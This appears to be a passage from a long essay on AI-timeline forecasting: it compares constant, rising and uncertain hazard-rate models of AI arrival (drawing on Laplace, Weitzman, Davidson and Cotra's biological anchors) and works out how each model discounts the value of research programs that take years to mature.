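where k is the estimated hazard rate at the start. The formula follows if the possible hazard rates have an exponential distribution, with low rates more likely than high ones and an average of k. With k at 5%, survival is 67% at ten years and exactly 50% at twenty, compared with 61% and 37% when the forecaster is sure of the 5%. The estimated hazard rate after twenty quiet years is 2.5%.

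Laplace's rule gives the same curve. Dividing the top and bottom of (N + 1)/(N + m + 1) by N + 1 gives 1/(1 + m/(N + 1)), so k is 1/(N + 1), which is 1/71 after seventy years of failure. For Davidson's central estimate, k is 1/369. A person who puts the present hazard rate at 5% and a person who uses Davidson's prior can therefore agree about the shape of the curve and disagree only about the starting hazard rate.

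Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the same arithmetic in interest rates. Economists discount future benefits by a yearly rate, but nobody knows what the right rate will be a century from now. Weitzman argued for averaging the discount factors (what a dollar in a given year is worth today under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. The factors for high rates shrink fastest and count for less and less in the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. If hazard rates replace interest rates, his weights become the revised odds in the table above, and the estimate falls towards 2%, or towards zero if the funder gives any weight to AI never arriving.

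His proof also shows that the estimate falls at a rate equal to the current variance of the possible rates. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2%, the variance is 0.04 squared, so the estimate initially falls by 0.16 percentage points a year. With 7% and 5%, it initially falls by only 0.01 points a year, and survival at twenty years is 31%, almost the same as for a flat 6%. The adjustment therefore matters to a funder who is very unsure about the hazard rate, but hardly matters if they know it to within about a percentage point.

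The uncertainty also has to be about something lasting. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that estimates Weitzman's effect from two centuries of American interest rates, finds lower rates for the distant future when the uncertain rate is persistent, meaning that a high rate in one year tends to be followed by high rates in later years. The AI example assumes complete persistence. If a coin toss set the rate at 10% or 2% each year instead, a year without AI would give no evidence about the next year's rate, and the chance of going twenty years without AI would be 31% rather than 40%. The difficulty of building AI is probably a lasting source of uncertainty, though next year's investment may not be.

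A forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of AI arrival can fall with each year that AI doesn't arrive, even if the forecaster doesn't think AI is getting harder to build. Ord (2023) explains why in *The Lindy Effect*. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer still to go. Many people think it requires a falling hazard rate, but Ord finds that when the size of the hazard rate is uncertain, the effect arises naturally with a constant rate and can arise even with an increasing one.

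### Are 1960 and 2026 the same kind of year?

The obvious objection to a constant yearly chance is that it treats 1960 and 2026 alike. In 1960, the few researchers working on AI had computers weaker than a pocket calculator. It seems odd to count their failure that year as the same evidence about AI as a failure today, and even odder to give both years the same chance of success.

Davidson himself calls the assumption unrealistic and gives two replies. One is that a forecaster can choose when to start counting, a date he calls the regime start-time, and ignore earlier failures. Someone who thinks that serious attempts had to wait for computers comparable to the brain could start in 2000. Under Laplace's rule, this lowers twenty-year survival as of 2026 from 78% to 57%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it falls only from 95% to 94%.

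Davidson's other reply is to give early years less weight. This addresses the view that humans have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year from 5000 BC as a full trial makes the chance of AGI by 2036 only 0.22%. Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so that the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials. The chance is then about 3%, not far below the 4.2% he got by starting in 1956.

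These replies deal well with the distant past, but they don't answer the objection. Davidson set the weights so that years from 1956 to 2020 averaged one trial each, and his main calendar-year calculation still counts 1960 as much as 2020. Ignoring the early decades of AI research wouldn't help much either. Even if we ignored all seventy years of failure, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give 94% survival over twenty years, so those failures aren't what makes the number high.

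Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order before AGI is possible. The yearly chance in these models starts very low, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, they agreed with his simpler framework to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. He says this argument isn't conclusive, since he tried only a few such models. It also assumes that the forecaster ignores how far the field has progressed. A factor of two matters for a slow research program, since doubling a constant hazard rate from 5% to 10% cuts the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after twenty years from 37% to 14%.

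The objection matters most for the forecast for future years. If 1960 deserves less weight than 2026 because fewer people were trying, with weaker machines, then 2036 may deserve more weight than 2026 for the same reason. Davidson accepted this point when he counted trials by researchers and computing power, and his estimates for 2036 rose two- to fourfold. A forecaster who discounts the early years but gives every future year the same chance needs a reason to think growth in effort is about to stop.

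## Modelling AI arrival with a rising yearly chance

People have put more effort into AI research in almost every decade since the 1950s. Whether growing effort raises the hazard rate (the yearly chance of arrival) depends on how fast the effort grows and how much effort AI is likely to need.

### From compute to a hazard rate

Suppose transformative AI arrives as soon as somebody trains a model with enough effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Nobody knows how much is enough. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the largest amount anyone has used so far, so that x goes up by 1 whenever that amount grows tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. Let F(x) be the probability, judged before anyone has tried, that an amount of x or less would suffice. Let f(x) be the density, the probability per order of magnitude around x. The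 hazard rate is then

h = f(x)/(1 - F(x)) × dx/dt

where dx/dt is the yearly growth of x.

The formula follows from the definition of a hazard rate. AI has not arrived if the required amount is above x, which has probability 1 - F(x). This probability falls at a yearly rate of f(x) times dx/dt. The hazard rate is that rate divided by the remaining probability, 1 - F(x).

The density f(x) is high if the forecaster originally thought AI was likely to need this level of compute. The remainder, 1 - F(x), shrinks as developers pass levels without success, and dividing by it updates the original forecast. A level that started with a 5% chance of being the one required has a 10% chance once developers have ruled out levels that held half the original probability. The last factor, dx/dt, is how fast developers move through the levels. If the chance of success is 10% per order of magnitude and effective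 compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (a little over threefold), the hazard rate is 5% a year.

### Why growing compute is not enough

If each further tenfold increase in effective compute has the same chance of being enough to produce AI, and compute grows at a steady rate, the hazard rate is constant. After twenty years of growth at half an order of magnitude a year, developers would have ten billion times as much effective compute, and a hazard rate that started at 5% would still be 5%.

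The hazard rate rises when compute grows faster. If growth speeds up from half an order of magnitude a year to a whole one, the hazard rate doubles, even if no level of compute is more promising than any other. Growth could speed up like this if AI systems took over some of the work of improving AI.

The hazard rate also rises if each failed step makes the next one likelier to succeed. Suppose a forecaster is sure that ten further orders of magnitude will be enough, and thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The density is 1/10. With growth of half an order a year, 10 - t/2 orders remain after t years, so the hazard rate is 0.5/(10 - t/2), or

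h(t) = 1/(20 - t)

The hazard rate is 5% now, 10% in year ten and 20% in year fifteen. It rises because fewer possibilities remain, even though growth is constant and the probability assigned to each year stays at 5 percentage points. The chance that AI has not arrived is 50% in year ten. It reaches zero in year twenty because the forecaster ruled out any requirement above ten orders of magnitude.

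Few people should be certain that the compute requirement lies within the range. If the forecaster leaves a 20% chance that it lies beyond the range, the hazard rate starts at 4%, reaches 6.7% in year ten and climbs to 20% just before year twenty. It then drops, and it falls to zero if the remaining 20% is the chance that no amount of compute is enough.

The hazard rate can fall much sooner. Suppose somebody gives even odds to two views. On one, the current way of building AI needs at most four more orders of magnitude. On the other, something important is missing, and the requirement could lie anywhere in the next twenty. With the same growth, the hazard rate rises from 7.5% now to nearly 19% just before year eight, drops to about 3% once the first view has been ruled out, and rises again to 5% by year twenty. A twenty-year program has a 25% chance of finishing before AI arrives, and most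 of the risk that AI arrives first falls in the program's first eight years.

### Davidson's trials by researchers and compute

Davidson made an early attempt to quantify how inputs to AI development affect the chance of AGI. Counting each calendar year as a trial, he estimated a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. His central estimate rose to 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI, and to 15% when he defined it as a 1% increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop one AI system. The three estimates correspond to average hazard rates of about 0.3%, 0.5% and 1% a year.

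He counted percentage increases because he assumed that each 1% improvement in the level of AI technology has the same chance of leading to AGI. He admits that this isn't a trivial claim. The assumption suits someone who can't say within several orders of magnitude how much effort AGI will take. It also means that if the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate, every year contains the same number of 1% improvements. There would be more researchers in 2036 than in 2026, but each 1% improvement would also take more work.

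His higher estimates therefore came mainly from AI research growing faster than other fields. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as it did when he counted by calendar year. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11.4% a year. With growth of 3% a year, his 8% estimate would have been 3.2%, lower than the calendar-year figure, and with growth of 21% it would have been 11%.

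For the compute version he also had to guess future spending. He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and he considered two costs for the most expensive training run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $4.6 million. The cheaper path gave an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 and the more expensive one 20%. Compute grows by about 0.21 orders of magnitude a year on the cheaper path and 0.40 on the more expensive one. On his assumptions, it had grown by about 0.28 a year since 1956, so only the more expensive path includes more trials per year than the past did.

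Even on that path, each failed trial lowers the estimated chance per trial, as under Laplace's rule, and this counteracts the rise in the yearly chance. More trials per year mean more failures to learn from, and the starting date matters more. Counting researcher-years from 2000 instead of 1956 raises his high-end estimate from 15% to 25%. His combined forecast was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so the average hazard rate falls from about 0.5% a year before 2036 to about 0.2% afterwards. A forecaster who thinks success becomes more likely with each order of magnitude needs a different distribution for the requirement.

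### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to supply one in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), using comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model. Epoch AI divides her method into two questions, which correspond to the two parts of the hazard formula: how much compute training would require with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it.

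Her unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them to train. She gave each biological comparison, or anchor, a probability of being the best guide:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized model that learns from brief tasks | 20% |
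| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same brain-sized model, learning from tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same model, learning from tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than even the evolution anchor | 10% |

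For the neural networks, she estimated training compute as

F × H × KP^α

In her notation, F is the computation per second of the model's experience, about 10^16 FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, which she expected to be about 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how the need for training data grows with size. H is the horizon, roughly how long the model must work at a task before it gets useful feedback on how well it did. H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so the median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

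Cotra then adjusted for amounts of computation people had already tried. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, or at least trained models with a massive economic impact. She set the probability below that level to about zero, reduced it by a diminishing amount up to 10^27, and scaled up what was left, which is the division by 1 - F(x) in the formula. The adjustment removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and about 10% under the short-horizon one, and hardly affected the others.

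She also reduced each anchor's weight to reflect those losses. Failure therefore raises the hazard rate within an anchor, by concentrating the probability on the levels still to come, but it also lowers the overall rate by moving weight towards anchors whose requirements are still far off.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The implied average hazard rate rises from 1% a year until 2031 to 2.8% a year from then until 2052, then falls to 1.9% a year for the rest of the century.

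### What changed after 2020

Cotra and Davidson have both changed their views since making these forecasts. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Davidson later built a model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that extends the biological anchors framework by allowing AI to speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

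Most of the error was in the growth of x. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but later measurements put the figure at 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the difference to algorithms, which had been getting 200% more efficient each year instead of the forecast 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition for this input, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn had noticed the problem earlier. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* has algorithmic efficiency doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's report. Even his figure was too slow, since a 200% yearly gain means doubling in under eight months.

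In the formula, correcting growth from 0.56 to 1.03 orders of magnitude a year raises the hazard rate by 85% at every level of x. A forecaster who had assumed a constant hazard of 5% would raise it to 9.3%, and the chance that AI does not arrive within twenty years would fall from 37% to 16%. The effect is larger if later levels of x are more promising than earlier ones, because developers reach them sooner. John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's later model, updated its estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate, and got a date for AGI of about 2030.

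Even if all these figures are right, compute may not determine when AI arrives. Forecasters in the tournament described in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gave longer timelines than Cotra's model produced from their inputs. AI will also probably arrive some time after the necessary compute becomes affordable. Hobbhahn guessed that engineering the model, training it and having it transform the economy could take up to four years.

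Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that the report expected AI too late. He thought researchers would find some new approach before the 2050s if the existing one took that long. The model can include a second, independent route to AI by adding its hazard rate to that of the first. If a new idea has a constant 1% chance a year of producing transformative AI without the required compute, the chance that AI has not arrived after twenty years is 18% lower than compute alone would imply. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such new approach had appeared by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the report did.

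### The exponentially rising model

For a grant decision, it is often enough to have a simple curve with a present rate and a growth rate. If the hazard rate is a now and grows continuously at g a year, it is a × exp(gt) after t years, and the cumulative hazard is

H(t) = (a/g)(exp(gt) - 1)

In the reference case, a is 2.9% and g is 10%. The hazard rate reaches 7.9% in year ten and 21% in year twenty. Over twenty years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.29 × 6.39, or 1.85, so the probability that AI has not arrived by then is exp(-1.85), about 16%.

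The starting rate of 2.9% was chosen to give the same ten-year survival as a constant 5%, so the two models differ only in how they divide the risk between earlier and later years. It also fits a plausible set of beliefs. Suppose the requirement follows a bell curve centred five orders of magnitude above today's level, with a standard deviation of five orders, and developers add half an order a year. Once the levels already tried are ruled out, the hazard rate is 2.9% now, 8.0% in year ten and 15% in year twenty. Survival is 59% at ten years and 19% at twenty, fairly close to the reference case. The bell curve's hazard grows more slowly later on, so the reference case is somewhat more pessimistic about the second decade.

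Another common form has H grow as a power of time:

H(t) = (t/b)^k

Here b is the number of years until H reaches 1. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is 2, it grows in proportion to time. With k at about 1.9 and b chosen to fit, the power form matches the reference case at both ten and twenty years. But its hazard rate starts at zero, so it gives a 95% chance that AI does not arrive in the first three years, compared with 90% in the reference case. That difference would matter to a funder with a three-year project. A present hazard of zero is also hard to defend when AI companies are training new models every few months.

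The remedy is to measure time from a date in the past, but the results then depend heavily on the date chosen. With k = 2 and a starting date of 1956, a hazard rate of 5% today rises to only 6.4% by 2046. The chance that AI doesn't arrive in those twenty years is 32%, much closer to the constant model's 37% than to the reference case's 16%. The exponential form avoids this problem because its growth rate doesn't depend on the starting date.

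### Does 99% follow soon after 50%?

If the hazard rate rises exponentially, arrival soon becomes nearly certain. In the reference case, the chance that AI has arrived reaches 50% in about year 12 and 99% in about year 28. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, it reaches 50% only slightly later, in year 14, but doesn't reach 99% until year 92.

Participants in online discussions of AI timelines have made a stronger claim. One argued that if compute follows Moore's law (the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips) and the risk of arrival is proportional to compute, then the chance that AI has arrived must reach 99% very soon after it reaches 50%. His example was 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. He added that it hardly matters whether a forecaster gives 10% or 90% for 2040, since both mean that AI arrives in the 2040s.

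The arithmetic is sound, given the premise. In the exponential model, the gap between a 50% and a 99% chance of arrival is at most about 1.9/g years. His three dates need a hazard rate that grows at about 38% a year, doubling in less than two years, which is roughly the pace people associate with Moore's law. But the premise makes each order of magnitude of effective compute ten times as promising as the one before. With effective compute growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a hazard rate of 2.9% a year would reach 92% within three years. Davidson's percentage trials assume the opposite extreme, that each order of magnitude is exactly as promising as the last. The reference case lies between these extremes, much nearer to Davidson's. At the same pace of growth, it makes each order of magnitude 22% more promising than the one before. The chance that AI has arrived then reaches 10%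 in year 3 and 90% in year 22, so it matters a great deal whether a forecaster gives 10% or 90% for 2040.

Another participant replied that nobody knows the growth rate, so a forecaster should average over a wide range of curves. Suppose the hazard rate is 2.9% now and its growth rate is equally likely to be 0%, 10% or 20% a year:

| Years without arrival | Survival, growth known to be 10% | Survival, growth uncertain | Hazard rate, growth known | Estimated hazard rate, growth uncertain |
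|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 58% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 14% | 58% | 3.4% |

The chance that AI has arrived reaches 50% in almost the same year as before, but it reaches 99% in year 121 instead of year 28, because the hazard rate never grows in a third of the cases. The chance that a twenty-year program finishes before AI arrives rises from 16% to 24%.

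The last column also shows that the estimated hazard rate rises and then falls, although the true rate doesn't fall in any of the three cases. The estimate falls for the same reason as with an unknown constant rate, but only once that effect outweighs the growth in the rate.

This reply seems methodologically right to me, and the history of the biological anchors model supports it. Hobbhahn criticised the original model for using single fixed values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices, which made it overconfident. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the model gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as the current median date. Allowing for uncertain growth would have put more probability on both very early and very late dates.

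### A slowdown in the formula

Growth in effective compute may slow, for instance because developers run short of money, chips or electricity. In the formula, the hazard rate at any given level of x is proportional to the growth of x. If growth falls by 80%, so does the hazard rate at that level.

For the forecaster who thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, the hazard rate in year ten, with five orders left, is 10% a year. If growth then slows from half an order of magnitude a year to a tenth, the hazard rate drops to 2%. It still rises from there, but developers now need fifty years instead of ten to cover the remaining five orders. The chance that AI has not arrived by year twenty is 40% instead of zero.

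The reference case assumes that effective compute grew steadily before the slowdown, so the hazard rose because x reached more promising levels. A year with growth at a fifth of the old rate then counts as a fifth of an ordinary year. If the slowdown begins in year ten, the following decade counts as two years, so survival at year twenty is 51%, the same as at year twelve without a slowdown. Without a slowdown, survival at year twenty would be 16%. Survival at year twenty rises to 70% if the slowdown begins in year five and falls to 32% if it begins in year fifteen.

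But developers keep their compute and algorithms during a slowdown, so x doesn't fall. If growth returns to its old pace, the hazard rate immediately goes back to what it would have been at that level of x. In the reference case, that is 9.6% a year after a slow decade starting in year ten.

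## Comparing survival and discounts at ten and twenty years

How much a rising hazard rate lowers the value of slow research, compared with a constant one, depends on which estimate the two models share. Two forecasters might agree on this year's risk but not the trend, or on the probability that AI arrives within ten years, or within twenty. The comparison for a twenty-year program is different in each case.

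### Three ways to match the models

Throughout the table below, the hazard rate in the rising model grows continuously at 10% a year. The unknown-constant model assumes that the rate never changes but that nobody knows its size. It uses the curve 1/(1 + kt), where k is the estimated hazard rate today.

| What the models share | Model | Hazard rate today | Survival at ten years | Survival at twenty years |
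|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate today | Constant | 5% | 61% | 37% |
| | Rising | 5% | 42% | 4% |
| | Unknown-constant | 5% | 67% | 50% |
| Ten-year survival | Constant | 5% | 61% | 37% |
| | Rising | 2.9% | 61% | 16% |
| | Unknown-constant | 6.5% | 61% | 44% |
| Twenty-year survival | Constant | 5% | 61% | 37% |
| | Rising | 1.6% | 76% | 37% |
| | Unknown-constant | 8.6% | 54% | 37% |

If both hazard rates start at 5%, the twenty-year program has a 37% chance of maturing before AI arrives under the constant rate and a 4% chance under the rising rate. The ten-year program's chance is also lower under the rising rate. Much of the gap in these rows arises because the rising rate puts the median arrival of AI much earlier, in year 9 instead of year 14.

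Matching the models at ten years removes most of this difference, since the medians are now in years 12 and 14. But the twenty-year program is still less than half as likely to mature in time under the rising model as under the constant one.

In the last three rows, research does better under the rising model. If two people agree that there is a 37% chance of no transformative AI within twenty years, the one who expects a rising hazard rate must think the early years are safer. A ten-year program then has a 76% chance of maturing in time under the rising model, compared with 61% under the constant model. So a rising hazard rate isn't always bad for research that takes a decade.

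It is best to match the models on whatever the forecaster can judge most reliably. Few people have a direct sense of this year's hazard rate, and a single year without AI is almost no evidence of whether it was 2.9% or 5%. People more often have a view about the next decade, or about a median date ten or fifteen years away, so the comparisons below match the models at ten years unless otherwise noted.

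A short rule then gives survival at twenty years. With a constant hazard rate, the second decade carries the same total hazard as the first, so H(20) is twice H(10) and

S(20) = S(10)^2

With a rising hazard rate, each moment in the second decade has exp(10g) times the hazard of the moment ten years earlier, where g is the growth rate. The second decade's total is therefore exp(10g) times the first decade's, which makes H(20) equal to H(10) × (1 + exp(10g)), and

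S(20) = S(10)^(1 + exp(10g))

With g at 10%, the exponent is 1 + 2.72 = 3.72, so the twenty-year survival probability is 0.607^3.72, or 0.156. The formula no longer contains the present hazard rate, so a funder needs only a ten-year survival probability and a growth rate to use it. For the unknown-constant curve, the same steps give S(20) = S(10)/(2 - S(10)).

Twenty-year survival depends heavily on how fast the hazard rate grows. With ten-year survival fixed at 61%, twenty-year survival is 27% if the hazard rate grows at 5% a year, 16% at 10%, 6% at 15% and 1.5% at 20%. Higher ten-year survival narrows the gap between the constant and rising models in relative terms but doesn't close it. If ten-year survival is 80%, twenty-year survival is 64% under the constant model and 44% under the rising one.

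### From survival to a discount

If a promised reward has a 60% chance of arriving, the promise is worth 60% of the reward. Said (2018) uses this example in *Hyperbolic discounting* to explain why a survival curve can also serve as a discount curve. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* builds a discount function for any hazard rate, constant or changing, by treating the reward like a machine that might break down before the delivery date. The discount factor for a date is the probability that the machine is still working then.

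For a research program that matures in year T, the survival discount is 1 - S(T), the share of its value that the funder should expect to lose because AI may arrive first. The equivalent annual discount rate is H(T)/T, the steady yearly rate that would produce the same loss.

| Twenty-year program | Constant | Rising | Unknown-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 37% | 16% | 44% |
| Survival discount | 63% | 84% | 56% |
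| Equivalent annual discount rate | 5.0% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Value needed to match a project usable in two years | 2.5 times | 6.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Value needed to match a program usable in ten years | 1.6 times | 3.9 times | 1.4 times |

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that a lender should charge interest in line with the borrower's risk of default per unit of time. If the lender expects that risk to rise, a twenty-year loan needs a higher yearly rate than a ten-year one. Similarly, in the rising model, the yearly rate is 5% for the ten-year program and 9.3% for the twenty-year program.

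The multiples in the last two rows are ratios of survival probabilities, as in the funder's original choice between two grants. Under all three models, a program that matures in ten years needs to be worth only about 1.5 times as much as the two-year project. Funders who disagree about the shape of the hazard rate could therefore agree on most ten-year grants.

What the forecasters agree on affects these multiples as much as which model they use. Under the rising model, the twenty-year program has to be worth about 22 times as much as the two-year project if both hazard rates start at 5% today. If the forecasters agree on twenty-year survival instead, it has to be worth 2.6 times as much, almost the same as under the constant model. Anyone who quotes a multiple for a rising hazard rate should say what they held fixed.

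A changing hazard rate can also reverse a choice between two projects when both move further into the future. Said describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The unknown-constant model gives the same pattern for research. Suppose the later of two results is worth 1.5 times as much as the earlier one before discounting. A funder should prefer the lesser result today, worth 1, to the better one in ten years, worth 1.5 × 0.61, or 0.91. But if the lesser result would come in year 10 and the better one in year 20, the funder should prefer the better one, which is worth 0.65 compared with 0.61.

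The rising model does the opposite. If the later result is worth twice as much, it is the better choice between today and year 10, but not between years 10 and 20, when its discounted value is 0.31 against 0.61 for the earlier result. Only a known constant rate gives the same answer however distant the two dates are. The reversals are rational here because the second decade carries a different risk from the first.

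### The price of a year's delay

Suppose the twenty-year program slips by a year. It now also has to survive the hazard between year 20 and year 21, and nothing else about its prospects changes. In the constant model, the delay reduces the program's expected value by 5%. In the rising model, the hazard rate has reached 21.5% by year 20 and is still growing, so the delay reduces expected value by 20%. In the unknown-constant model, the reduction is less than 3%.

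The equivalent annual rate misstates the loss from a delay because it averages over the whole period. A manager who used the rising model's average of 9.3% would predict that a delay loses about 9% of the expected value, less than half of the true loss.

A delay at the beginning causes the same loss. If a committee takes an extra year to approve the grant and the work then proceeds as planned, the results arrive in year 21 instead of year 20, and the program loses 20% of its expected value, even though this year's hazard rate may be only 2.9%. The committee could easily underestimate this loss if it judged the delay by the present risk.

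In the rising model, finishing in year 19 instead of year 20 raises the program's expected value by 23%. If the program was barely worth its cost before, the funder could pay up to 23% more for a credible plan to save that year. In the constant model, the same plan would justify paying about 5% more.

These percentages measure a program's gain relative to its own value before the speedup. A funder who can speed up only one of two programs should instead compare the gains as shares of the programs' full value. For example, two programs might be equally valuable if they matured in time, with one due in year 13 and the other in year 21. In the rising model, saving a year raises the first program's survival from 46% to 51% and the second's from 12% to 16%. The second program's proportional gain is larger, about 25% compared with 11%, but its survival rises by only 3.2 percentage points, compared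 with 4.9 for the first. If saving a year costs the same for both, speeding up the program due in year 13 is the better use of the money.

### When the completion date is uncertain

The completion date of a research program is uncertain. If the speed of the research is independent of the speed of AI progress, the chance that the program finishes before AI arrives is the average of S(T) over its possible completion dates, weighted by their probabilities. Putting the average date into the survival formula gives a different answer, sometimes a very different one.

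Suppose the program's completion date has an exponential distribution with an average of twenty years, so its rate of finishing is a constant 5% a year. If AI also arrives at a constant 5% a year, the program has a 50% chance of finishing first. Under the rising model, the chance is 43%. With a fixed completion date in year 20, the chances were 37% and 16%, so making the date uncertain cuts the gap between the two models from 21 percentage points to 7.

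If the program's duration follows an exponential distribution with an average of twenty years, it has a 39% chance of finishing within ten. During those ten years, survival is slightly higher under the rising model than under the constant one. Finishes in the first ten years therefore contribute similar amounts under both models, 33 of the rising model's 43 percentage points and 32 of the constant model's 50. The gap between the totals comes from later finishes, which add 10 points under the rising model and 18 under the constant one.

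But few real programs could have such a wide spread. The exponential distribution makes completion more likely in the first year than in any other, with a 5% chance that the program is finished and in use by the end of it. It also implies that a team that has worked for ten years should expect to need another twenty. The distribution might describe a search for one unpredictable insight that people could use as soon as someone had it. A program that has to develop a theory, build an application, test it and teach it to other teams can't finish in a year.

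Less extreme assumptions give results between the two:

| Completion date | Constant | Rising | Unknown-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 for certain | 37% | 16% | 44% |
| Year 15 or year 25, even odds | 38% | 20% | 44% |
| Twelve years, then an exponential wait averaging eight | 39% | 24% | 45% |
| Year 10 or year 30, even odds | 41% | 31% | 47% |
| Exponential, averaging twenty years | 50% | 43% | 55% |

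The third row is probably the most realistic for a theory with a long chain of steps that people have to complete in order. It raises survival under the rising model by half, from 16% to 24%, but the program is still far worse off than under the constant model.

Uncertainty about how long a project will take helps in these examples because the survival curve is flattening by year 20, so finishing five years early raises the chance of maturing in time by more than finishing five years late lowers it. The same uncertainty can hurt a shorter project. In the rising model, the curve keeps getting steeper until about year 12, so a project with even odds of taking two or ten years has a 77% chance of maturing in time, compared with 79% for one that will certainly take six.

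All of these spreads also keep the average at twenty years, which may be too short. In the comments on Ord's essay for Forethought, one reader gave the illustrative example of a project he would expect to take six months, but which would come to four if he added up the steps, because they leave out unexpected delays. A funder who adds up the lengths of a program's stages leaves out those delays too. If a twenty-year program overran in the same proportion, it would take thirty years, and survival would be 22% under the constant model and 0.4% under the rising one. A funder should adjust the average for delays before counting the chance of an early finish.

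### Ord's five-year book

In his essay for Forethought, Ord applies this reasoning to his own work. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There was enough time, and he considers the book one of the best things he has done. After finishing it, he believed there wasn't enough time for another book, but he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

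Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within the five years that a book needs. This is a survival discount of 20%, which leaves 80% of the book's value. To be the better choice, the book must be worth more than 1.25 times as much as something he could finish immediately. Ord accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he would regret writing the book, but the 80% already accounts for that chance, and he doesn't count the regret as a further reason against writing.

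In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of his interview with Wiblin, he imagines a tenfold advantage for some slow projects. That would outweigh even the rising model's 84% discount on a twenty-year program, which needs to be worth only 6 times as much as a two-year project. Whether a particular program has a tenfold advantage is much harder to establish than the discount.

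Someone with shorter timelines would apply a larger discount. Another commenter on the essay gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. If that event were the deadline, the book would keep half its value, so it would need to be worth twice as much as an immediate alternative. The commenter's milestone probably comes before Ord's, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look. Even with the larger discount, a book several times better than the author's next best option could still be worth writing.

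Ord's estimate also doesn't specify the shape of the hazard rate, but the shape matters little for a five-year book. A 1 in 5 chance over five years implies a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year, and delaying publication by a year would then reduce the book's expected value by 4.4%. If the hazard rate instead grew by 10% a year and gave the same 1 in 5 chance, the delay would reduce it by 5.8%. Over twenty years, however, the probability of survival is 41% with the constant rate, 11% with the rising rate, and 50% with the unknown-constant model.

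Some projects keep producing benefits after they mature. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Within five years of his first idea, dozens of people were working on such projects, and after seventeen years the organisation had more than 10,000 members. A funder can treat each year's additional benefit as a small project with its own maturity date. Suppose a movement's value builds up evenly between year 5 and year 20, and each addition counts only if AI hasn't arrived by then. If the risk of AI arriving in the first five years is again 1 in 5, the movement keeps 58% of its value under the constant model and 43% under the rising one. Applying the book's 80% to the whole movement would overstate its value under both models.

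### One discount rate for every date

It is tempting to settle on a single yearly discount rate for AI timelines and apply it to every proposal. This is correct if the hazard rate is constant and known. In the other models, the right rate depends on when the research matures:

| Maturity date | Constant | Rising | Unknown-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 5.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Year 5 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
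| Year 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Year 20 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Year 30 | 5.0% | 18.5% | 3.6% |

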